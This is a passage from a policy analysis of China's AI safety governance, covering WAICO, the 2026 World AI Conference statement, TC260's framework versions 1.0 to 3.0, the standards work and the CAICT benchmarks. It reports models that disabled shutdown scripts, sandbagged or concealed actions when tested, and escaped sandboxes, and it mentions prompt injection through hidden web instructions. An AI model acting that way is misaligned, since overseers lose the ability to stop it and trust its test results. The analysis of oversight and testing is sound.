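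Caixin Global saw WAICO as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead global AI standards. If WAICO wrote standards, it would compete with the bodies the 2025 plan relied on. So far, however, its declared priorities are practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, according to the ministry's spokesperson, quoted by Mchunu. That sounds more like a development agency than a standards body. Thome noted in August 2026 that little was yet known about WAICO.

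Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was cautious about its prospects in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists. Schaefer wrote that China's earlier attempts to set up organisations for governing technology had not been especially successful, but that this offer was more attractive than most because developing countries cannot easily afford the best American models.

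### The 2026 conference statement and Xi's speech

The chair of the 2026 conference issued a fifteen-point statement, which Jiemian published in English as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). It does not bind the countries that attended, but it shows how the hosts' concerns have changed since 2025.

The wording on standards is close to the 2025 wording and covers "security, industrial and ethical standards". The chair added that countries should recognise each other's standards to reduce the cost of cooperation. Algorithmic bias and the three international standards bodies no longer appear.

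The statement is much more specific about severe risk than the 2025 plan is. The chair called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI that "always remains under human control". The chair described frontier AI as a potential threat to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and said leading companies should therefore do research "with prudence" and add guardrails to their models. The chair also called for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and do, and for crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" to deal with terrorists and organised criminals who misuse AI.

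The emphasis on infrastructure was in line with discussion at the conference. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Sixth Tone that people in China were discussing cybersecurity and critical infrastructure more, especially the risks from frontier models. But the chair's statement does not mention CBRN weapons, and it sets no test or threshold, so a company could claim to have the "necessary guardrails" regardless of what its model can do.

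Xi spoke at the conference for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asked countries to coordinate their technical standards as well as their strategies and rules. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Near the end, he called for efforts to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

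Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, said this was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. A warning to the Politburo in January had concerned future technologies in general. The Chinese phrase, *fangfan shikong* (防范失控), doesn't specify what might get out of control. Arcesati thought it probably referred to AI systems going wrong, but doubted that China's leaders were worried about the same failures as researchers abroad. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, suggested a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Xi did not mention any test for detecting loss of control or any safeguard against it.

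In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, described a small but real change in Chinese officials' attitude. Lu argued that officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as remote while Chinese models lagged, but have more reason to engage now that those models are close to the frontier. Lu also noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

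Implementation has been uneven. *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that a Chinese official spoke in July 2026 of having "advanced the implementation" of the 2025 plan. Specific departments have since taken responsibility for the economic side of the agenda. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The clearest equivalent on safety is an initiative on governing AI agents, which the Cyberspace Administration released with the commission. No comparable document makes anyone responsible for the 2025 plan's proposals for threat sharing and emergency response.

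Experts working with Chinese institutions have been more explicit about catastrophic risk. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, released *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), whose contributors included CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and several foreign institutes. The report lists loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as the main catastrophic risks. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, set thresholds in advance, and keep the means to shut a system down. Of the 24 countries assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses, without which governments would have little threat information to share. The report does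 not represent the position of any government.

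## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, warned about weapons and loss of control in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which lists AI risks and ways to address them. The Shanghai action plan, released ten months later, omitted both. TC260 has published a new version of the framework every September since, and the third covers AI systems that resist their operators most extensively.

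### Who writes the framework and what force it has

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides the work, and many other bodies take part, including companies that it regulates. CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 together with TC260. Sheehan and Singer's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), found that the acknowledgements in that version include leading universities and laboratories as well as Alibaba and Huawei. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 brought in research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies for version 3.0: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own data and technology support centre.

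The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary risk management framework, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster. TC260 published version 1.0 and only four months later issued a draft map of the standards needed to carry it out, which gives their prediction some support.

Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. In the Chinese text of the interview, reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen called the framework a ruler for measuring companies. Its usefulness as a benchmark depends largely on how precisely TC260 describes each risk and remedy.

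### How risks and countermeasures fit together

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks into three families:

- **Inherent risks** are flaws in the technology itself, such as a model that makes things up.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI, as when a criminal uses it to break into a network.
- **Derivative risks** are wider effects on society, culture and the environment. AI slipping out of human control also appears here.

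Version 1.0 had only the first two families, and TC260 added the third in 2.0. The next chapter of 3.0 gives technical countermeasures under the same three headings. Later chapters add policies for the government and separate guidelines for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI.

Companies are meant to be able to look up a problem and find the remedy, but the remedies vary a good deal in quality. For weapons, version 2.0 tells developers to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from training. An auditor could check that at least roughly by searching the data. For flaws that spread from open-source models, the countermeasure is that assessment "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, with good reason, since a company could comply by adding one question to a checklist.

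### What changed from version to version

Version 2.0 kept the overall structure of 1.0 but refined the classification and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Version 3.0 is more of a response to events, and TC260 says in the preface that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

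| Item | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | A flaw in algorithms and data | Much the same | Much the same, with a warning about synthetic data |
| Content | False, harmful or illegal output | A continuing priority | Illegal output, including output that attackers provoke |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a base model pass to products built on it | The same, and criminals can train malicious models | Users can strip out safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
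| Cyberattack | People misuse AI to attack | People misuse AI to attack | The same, and agents may attack without anyone asking them to |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | A separate category and an annex |
| Loss of control | A future possibility | A sudden leap in intelligence could lead to it | Early signs in tests, and a warning about self-improving AI |

The framework's treatment of bias has changed least. In 1.0, TC260 told developers to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex and age. In 3.0, it attributes bias to how designers choose and weight the features a system considers, and to poor or overly uniform data. It adds that bad labelling and synthetic (computer-generated) training data can amplify bias. These explanations are sensible, but they don't define how much bias is unacceptable.

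Content risks have much more legal force behind them than their place among the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 suggests. Sheehan and Singer point out that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a supporting role, and they expect this to continue. In version 3.0, the same concern appears in entries on quite different technical problems. For example, TC260 lists illegal output both as one result of badly chosen training data and as the aim of attackers who hide instructions in a model's input.

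### Weapons knowledge

In version 1.0, TC260 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It classed this danger as misuse of dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and military applications.

Version 2.0 explains more fully how this might happen. Its heading refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning control over information, not over an AI system. According to the framework, a model learns from a huge range of text, some of it relevant to weapons. Extremists and terrorists could then retrieve this knowledge through "retrieval-augmented generation capabilities", which let a model look up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer consider the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that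 training a modern model inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge.

Removing weapons data from training only partly addresses this danger. It makes a model less knowledgeable, but the model could still fetch a paper on toxins when a user asks. Users could also restore the missing data by further training an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone also has to decide what counts as sensitive, because ordinary chemistry and microbiology courses teach much of what a weapon maker needs to know.

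A test would avoid some of these problems because it would measure what the finished model can do, regardless of what went into it. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that TC260 and Anthropic share some concerns. TC260 mentions weapons of mass destruction and AI that copies itself without permission, while Anthropic's safety policy covers help with CBRN weapons and AI that does AI research by itself. The post treats this overlap as a sign that catastrophic risk is on the Communist Party's agenda. That seems right, but the overlap is in the dangers they name, and company policies also set capability thresholds.

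Weapons are less prominent in the opening of 3.0. In the preface, TC260 names automated cyberattacks, the spread of digital risks into the physical world, and self-improving AI as new risks of the past year.

### Open models, cyberattacks and agents

TC260's discussion of the dangers of open-weight models in version 2.0 was significant because Chinese companies have released many of the leading ones. Sheehan and Singer describe it as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of those dangers. The drafters worried that a defect in a popular base model could spread to every product that other companies build on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'".

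In version 3.0, TC260 moves closer to the central problem by noting that anyone who has downloaded a model can remove or weaken its safeguards, and that the developer cannot update all the copies. But the same entry has an even longer list of complaints about closed models: their developers alone design the safeguards, the rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. This even-handedness suits Chinese developers. The complaints are fair, but they concern a different kind of failure from the removal of safeguards, because an opaque safeguard may still stop somebody from making a nerve agent.

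Version 3.0 also lists things that people must not do when they download and use open-source models, according to the interviewer in 华侨网. Such a list could help an honest company know what is prohibited.

Version 3.0 gives cyberattack its own category, with three entries. The first is the old worry that AI lets unskilled people carry out complex attacks, now by giving instructions in ordinary language. The second is that defences built on fixed rules and samples of past attacks may fail against attacks that adapt. Here TC260 adds that uneven progress in AI is upsetting the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a similar point the day before 3.0 came out, writing that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to *How China is preparing for the risk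 of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This part of the framework therefore concerns foreign rivals as much as Chinese developers.

The third entry describes a new kind of risk: an agent with a legitimate task might overstep its rules, form the intention to attack a computer system, and carry out the attack by itself. TC260 says that severe cases could lead to a large-scale incident with no advance warning. Because no person intends the attack, this is a loss of control as well as a cybersecurity problem, and a rule against malicious users would not prevent it.

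The category for agents covers more ordinary failures:

- somebody steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs;
- the agent misunderstands its instructions, or an attacker redirects it to a different goal;
- a tool or plug-in that the agent calls on turns out to be compromised;
- false information gets into the agent's memory and spoils later decisions.

A separate category covers robots and other physical machines, where a hallucination can injure someone and one faulty machine can disrupt a whole fleet. Wen argued that giving agents and robots their own categories reflects a "structural shift" in governance, from regulating real-world behaviour that moved online to regulating actions that begin in software and affect the physical world.

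TC260 also included a separate annex with a risk management framework for agents. It takes up nine of the document's 48 pages in Chinese, compared with three for the annex on grading risks. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an earlier TC260 report on agents was mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also proposed limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

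### Loss of control moves from the future to the present

Version 1.0, released in 2024, treated loss of control as a distant scenario. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control. A year later, version 2.0 added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could trigger this scenario. It also introduced a governing principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to threats to human survival and to "AI breaking loose". In another commentary, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology called the extreme risks one of the most important updates in 2.0.

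A major state-affiliated think tank, however, acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term, according to a later issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China.

By September 2026, TC260 was describing some of this behaviour as having already happened. It lists the behaviour next to hallucinations, on the first list in the risk chapter. According to the entry, to complete a task, a model may break rules, access systems and outside resources without permission, and bypass security. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's commands.

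A box beside the entry gives examples from what TC260 calls industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others broke out of a test environment into real external systems to raise their scores. This last example appears to refer to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

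TC260 does not name the companies that made these models. At least one Chinese model has done something similar. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) in which the UK's AI Security Institute was examining it.

This description is more useful than the one from 2024 because any competent laboratory can test whether a model shuts down when told to, whereas none knows how to test for self-awareness.

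In the preface, TC260 goes further, writing that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively (each improvement helping to produce the next). It asks whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them, and calls for attention and vigilance. It does not say what to monitor. Possible measures include how much of a laboratory's research AI does without human help and how quickly each generation of models arrives.

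### Following one risk through the framework

Suppose a Chinese developer builds a coding agent and runs it privately before release. Engineers notice that it sometimes rewrites the script meant to shut it down. What should they do under the framework?

Engineers whose agent resists shutdown would easily find the relevant risk entry, because it describes almost exactly this behaviour. But the entry sets no rate at which the behaviour becomes unacceptable. Most engineers would be alarmed if the agent resisted in one trial out of ten. A rate of one in 100,000 might look like noise, but in a product with millions of users it would come up every day. The entry also does not specify how many trials to run or whether the engineers should try to provoke the agent.

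As a countermeasure, version 2.0 recommends "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker here cuts off a system when something goes badly wrong. An appendix adds that people should have a control system at critical stages and keep the final decision.

A circuit breaker is a good idea, but this agent interferes with the off switch. The engineers would need to know what trips the breaker and whether it works on a model that resists shutdown. That could mean putting the switch on separate hardware that the agent cannot reach, then testing it many times under pressure. In its box on shutdown, TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour creates new challenges for interrupting a system and for the validity of safety tests. The 2025 remedy relies on both interruption and valid tests.

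Then comes the grade. In version 1.0 TC260 had suggested registering systems whose computing and reasoning power passed a certain threshold, but it never said what the threshold was. Version 2.0 replaced this rough idea with five grades of risk. Three factors determine the grade:

| Factor | The developer's agent | What the engineers would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Level of intelligence | High | Which test measures it, and what score counts as high |
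| Application | Writing code, an ordinary commercial use | Whether access to a company's servers makes it a sensitive use |
| Scale | A few dozen engineers | Whether to count users, copies of the agent or the computers it can reach |

The agent could receive a modest grade because it does routine work for very few people. Scale is a sensible factor for a hiring tool, where harm grows with the number of applicants, but it works badly for a powerful model under test, which has no customers and can still break into other people's computers. A grading rule for loss of control would have to let a high capability score outweigh the other two factors.

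Sheehan and Singer found the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". The drafters wanted regulators in each industry to adapt it. Ten days after releasing 2.0, TC260 also invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading. But a general-purpose model belongs to no particular industry, so there may be no regulator responsible for it. Version 3.0 keeps the same three factors, and 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, says the new version puts more emphasis than earlier ones on matching safety measures to the grade. This makes the cut-offs between grades more important.

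Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that the system of checks combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. Li also said that testing would change as the technology did. This design is reasonable, but third-party verification may be optional in practice, since The Straits Times reported that Chinese standards "allow" developers to commission it.

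Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the regulator's data and technology support centre, said in 央广网 that China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. The engineers in this example would need something like the guardrail testing. Wang's centre helped to draft 3.0, so the admission carries more weight than it would from an outside critic.

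If the agent failed a test, the framework would impose no penalty. A regulator could use the compulsory filing process to block the launch of a public chatbot, but the agent in this example is still in private use. In separate guidelines on agents from May 2026, the regulator and other bodies tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, but again set no level that developers must reach. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

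### Innovation as the first priority

The first sentence of TC260's chapter of principles calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". It also makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance, and gives development and security equal weight. These phrases date from version 1.0, so they do not mark a retreat from safety, but they don't fit together well. If a test showed that a promising model was dangerous, an official could quote the sentence to justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

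Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. The first principle in version 3.0 is consistent with that judgment. It promises a tolerant attitude to research and supports regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out new products under supervision with some room for mistakes. It makes an exception for risks to the public, national security or human survival, and calls for timely measures against them. A sandbox can allow for most mistakes by a customer service bot because they are easy to correct, but it is a poor fit for failures that nobody can undo.

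Wen rejected a fixed balance between the two aims, arguing that safety measures should become stricter when developers find higher risks as they innovate, and looser when they find lower ones. This attractive approach is close to how company safety policies work. It depends on measuring the risk, so the gap that Wang described affects it too.

The opening sentence in 3.0 also calls for active study of consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is the most direct reference to catastrophic risk in any of the Chinese documents discussed so far. However, it calls only for studying norms, which others would then have to agree on before they could become rules. The sentence does not define "catastrophic" or set a deadline.

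### Foreign or domestic readers?

How seriously to take the framework's warnings about weapons and loss of control depends on its intended audience. If TC260 wrote it mainly to impress foreign governments, China gives up nothing by including them. If TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese regulators and developers, the warnings indicate what future rules will cover.

Several observers have stressed the framework's foreign audience. Oxford Analytica's *China seeks to shape global AI safety* took the 2024 framework as a sign of Beijing's ambition to shape AI safety governance worldwide. Lin's (2025) *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, presented version 2.0 to English readers as a guideline for global collaboration.

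Sheehan and Singer accept some of the evidence for this view. TC260 said it wrote version 1.0 to carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments. The first two versions came with official English translations, and the drafters called for countries to share information about threats. But Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly domestic, for two reasons. Version 1.0 had quickly led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a thoroughly domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was only a week away. At the UN meetings, China instead launched an initiative on spreading AI through the economy. In their view, the framework offers other countries an example to follow but does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

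The first reason is much stronger, because standards take time and money and affect companies. A launch date is weak evidence, since a government can address two audiences in the same week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* supports the domestic reading on different grounds. It argues that yearly updates through TC260 keep the Cyberspace Administration influential at home, while a new world organisation would represent China and its allies abroad.

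Version 3.0 complicates this division of labour. TC260 again released it at Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan, and most of it is guidance that only companies and regulators could use. But it also comes with a complete English text, and it gives the new World AI Cooperation Organization a leading role in international cooperation. It calls on countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, as Xi had in July. It also lists as a safety risk that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese developers already know this, so the complaint is probably meant for Washington.

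Different parts of 3.0 are probably meant for different readers. The annex on agents looks like the groundwork for Chinese standards. On catastrophic risk, 3.0 calls for consensus on norms, which suggests that TC260 expects them to come from talks with other countries. If so, Chinese developers will probably have detailed rules on agents' passwords and permissions well before they have a rule on what information about pathogens a model may contain.

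## The standards and tests China has written so far

A warning in TC260's framework becomes binding on companies only after three more steps. TC260 adds the subject to its list of planned standards, a drafting group writes a standard, and the Cyberspace Administration of China or a ministry issues a regulation that relies on it. The labelling of AI-generated content has completed all three steps, while weapons and loss of control are still near the start of the process.

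### From the framework to a binding rule

The AI Safety Standards System (V1.0) is a draft list of standards that TC260 opened for comment in January 2025. An annex matches the standards to the framework's risks, according to SESEC (2025). By then TC260 had published 16 documents on AI security: 12 recommended national standards, one technical document and three practice guides. It was working on eight more, only one of them compulsory. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) notes that the system also covers testing and evaluation, where a capability test would belong.

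Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found that TC260 had approved or begun standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, but had only planned standards on loss of control, alignment, agents and guardrails. One planned standard, the "AI Safety Guardrails Construction Guide", was meant to address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was writing it. Concordia AI's account of the frontier topics does not include biological or chemical weapons.

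Labelling moved much faster. TC260 had a standard on watermarks by 2023. In September 2024 the regulator published a draft rule requiring visible and invisible marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and giving new duties to the platforms that distribute them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The regulator and three other agencies issued the final rule in March 2025, together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, on how to make the labels. Both took effect in September 2025.

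This supports Sheehan and Singer's view that China can turn voluntary guidance into binding rules quickly. But work on labels began a year before the framework existed, so the framework accounts for little of the speed. The regulator already wanted labels, and an inspector can check for one by looking at a file. A test of whether a model helps someone make a pathogen needs specialists, secrecy and an agreed pass mark, and no Chinese regulation depends on its result.

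Officials tend to report progress on standards as totals. A vice minister of industry said in August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (*China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). In November the market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular industries (People's Daily, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). These totals suggest that China has comfortably met the 2024 targets for the number of standards, although the targets counted only new ones. The totals don't show how many of the standards limit what a model may do.

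### A working group for AI safety

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a separate working group for AI safety standards (Trivium China, *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards*, 2026). The work had previously belonged mainly to a group on emerging technologies that also dealt with quantum computing.

The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute whose researchers have published tests for self-replication in AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists four vice-chairs, from the national computer emergency response centre, the think tank CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. The group is well suited to work on cyberattacks, but none of the five comes from a public health or biosecurity body, so it would need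 outside help to write a test for biological weapons.

At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The group then had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). Concordia AI has since joined, so it now reports on a group it belongs to.

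The members discussed eight new proposals at that meeting. At the second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). WG9's leaders don't expect to publish one of the most advanced proposals, on human-like chatbots, as a standard until April 2027.

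### The six priorities of April 2026

On 4 April TC260 published six priorities for the year. Drafts or detailed proposals exist for four of them, but much less is public about the other two, capability maturity and guardrails.

| Priority | Which harm? | What is the measure? | At what level? | Who checks? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying and grading AI applications | Harm to networks, information, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics | Likelihood and severity | Five grades | The developer or operator | Left to other rules |
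| Maturity of security capability | Open | An organisation's security work, to judge by the title | Open | Open | Open |
| Human-like services | Over-reliance, loss of privacy, harm to children, harmful content | Still under debate | Basic and enhanced tiers | Probably regulators | Unlawful to offer, once the standard is in force |
| Agents | Misused permissions and tools, data leaks, unsafe operations | Whether the required controls exist | People must be able to intervene in "high-risk" operations | Probably regulators | Unlawful to offer, once the standard is in force |
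| Guardrails | Loss of control, in the 2025 plan | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Data security and personal information | Leaks and misuse of users' data | Specific design features | For one feature, four clicks | Regular compliance audits | Nothing by itself |

The grading standard matters most for catastrophic risk, because a grade could later trigger stricter duties. TC260 released a draft in July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026), a company first classifies its application by setting, task, and level of capability and autonomy, then assesses how likely and how severe each risk is. The highest applicable grade becomes the overall grade.

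That last rule partly corrects a weakness in the framework, where having a modest number of users could lower a dangerous system's grade. Under the draft, one severe risk is enough for a high grade. But likelihood still counts, and nobody has good data on the likelihood of an event that has never happened. A company that believes its agent is very unlikely to escape could give it a low grade in good faith. Because the draft grades applications, it also might not cover a model that no one has yet built into a product.

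Capability maturity, like ISO/IEC 42001, probably concerns how well an organisation manages its work rather than what its model can do.

The most exact requirement, in a proposed guideline on personal information, is that users be able to opt out within four clicks of having their data used for training. Any user could check this. The guideline would also require that data users delete no longer appear in a model's output. The guardrails priority, the only one that TC260's earlier plans tie to loss of control, has no requirement this concrete.

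### Agents and emergencies

TC260's work on agents sped up after security warnings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. In February the industry ministry warned about some versions through its vulnerability database. In March the emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the risks. TC260 drafted a practice guide on how to install, configure, use and remove the software safely.

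TC260 followed with a more systematic 90-page report, which identified 11 threats to agents and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years, according to AI Safety in China. These include standards for testing agents, connecting them securely and having several agents work together. In July, TC260 opened a two-week consultation on security when agents interact, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026).

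The most binding proposal is a compulsory standard for agent applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China requested it, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. The standard would cover identity checks, access to systems and tools, activity logs, human intervention in high-risk operations, and emergency shutdown. SESEC reports objections that the definition of an agent is unclear, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could come too early.

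The definition is a problem for enforcement. The objection about timing is weaker, since agents already have access to people's files and a requirement for a working off switch should stay useful as the technology changes. If TC260 adopts the standard, it will be the closest thing in Chinese law to a safeguard against loss of control. Its value would then depend on the shutdown test, because stopping when a tester presses a button is weak evidence of how an agent would respond in the middle of a task it was persistently pursuing.

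In September 2025 TC260 also published emergency response guidelines for AI service providers, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes in detail. They cover harmful content, data breaches, and attacks on the AI system itself. They sort incidents into four levels based on the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. Large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level down.

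The guidelines tell providers to set up response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, notify regulators of significant incidents and, if necessary, suspend a service or retrain a model. They mention frontier risks only briefly, classing a chatbot that shares hacking techniques as a content incident but leaving out other dangerous misuse and loss of control. Concordia AI reasonably argues that the teams and reporting channels could also be used in a worse emergency. The teams would need different drills, though, because suspending a service works when a chatbot spreads rumours but would not stop a copy of the model that has reached somebody else's server.

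### What CAICT tests

CAICT, which works under the industry ministry, has run an AI safety benchmark since April 2024. The first version covered unusual topics such as a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models.

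The coding tests were still informative because they measured dangerous help directly, which the framework does not do. CAICT tested 15 open-source models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time. But some working attack code is freely available online, so without a comparison group using only a search engine, the success rate does not show how much the models added.

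In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added a frontier dimension covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. It also added tests for agents and for particular settings, such as energy and finance. If CAICT had run all of these tests and published the results, China would have had a state-backed equivalent of the capability tests in company safety policies.

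CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, including tests of the security of coding models, AI smartphones and development platforms, and of the share of coding that AI does by itself, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Concordia AI found that the announced categories covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks. Companies can choose not to register, so one with a worrying model can avoid the tests. CAICT issues certificates to companies but anonymises most of the results it publishes.

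CAICT's priorities help explain the gap. Its November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity, and gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority. Loss of control rates very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. Leaks from chatbots in some industries rank higher, at medium, because they are likely, though less serious. The report still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

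Ranking risks by likelihood makes less sense when the possible harms differ in size, as they do here. Even a small chance of an irreversible disaster may deserve more effort than frequent leaks. The estimate of "low near-term likelihood" also became harder to defend ten months later, when TC260 described models that had disabled their own shutdown scripts and broken out of test environments, although those incidents fall well short of a permanent loss of control.

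CAICT's report does not discuss CBRN weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger. The report acknowledges that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

In July 2026 another research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to build a second state benchmark, which follows the Chinese pattern. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark is meant to cover 31 specific risks. The 2025 national standard on generative AI, which starts with "core socialist values", has the same number, so the designers probably borrowed its list.

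Private testers have gone further on frontier AI. Concordia AI monitors models itself, though it has no power to make developers respond. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

### What binds companies now

The strictest Chinese rules still concern what public AI services produce. China Briefing reports that more than 700 generative models had gone through compulsory registration by the end of 2025. Regulators use the registration mainly to check content. The labelling rule also applies to public AI services.

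Article 20, which legislators added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, creates no new duty for AI developers. It is in a chapter on what the state will promote, and under it the state supports AI research, improves ethics guidelines and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article does not mention the misuse of AI for cyberattacks.

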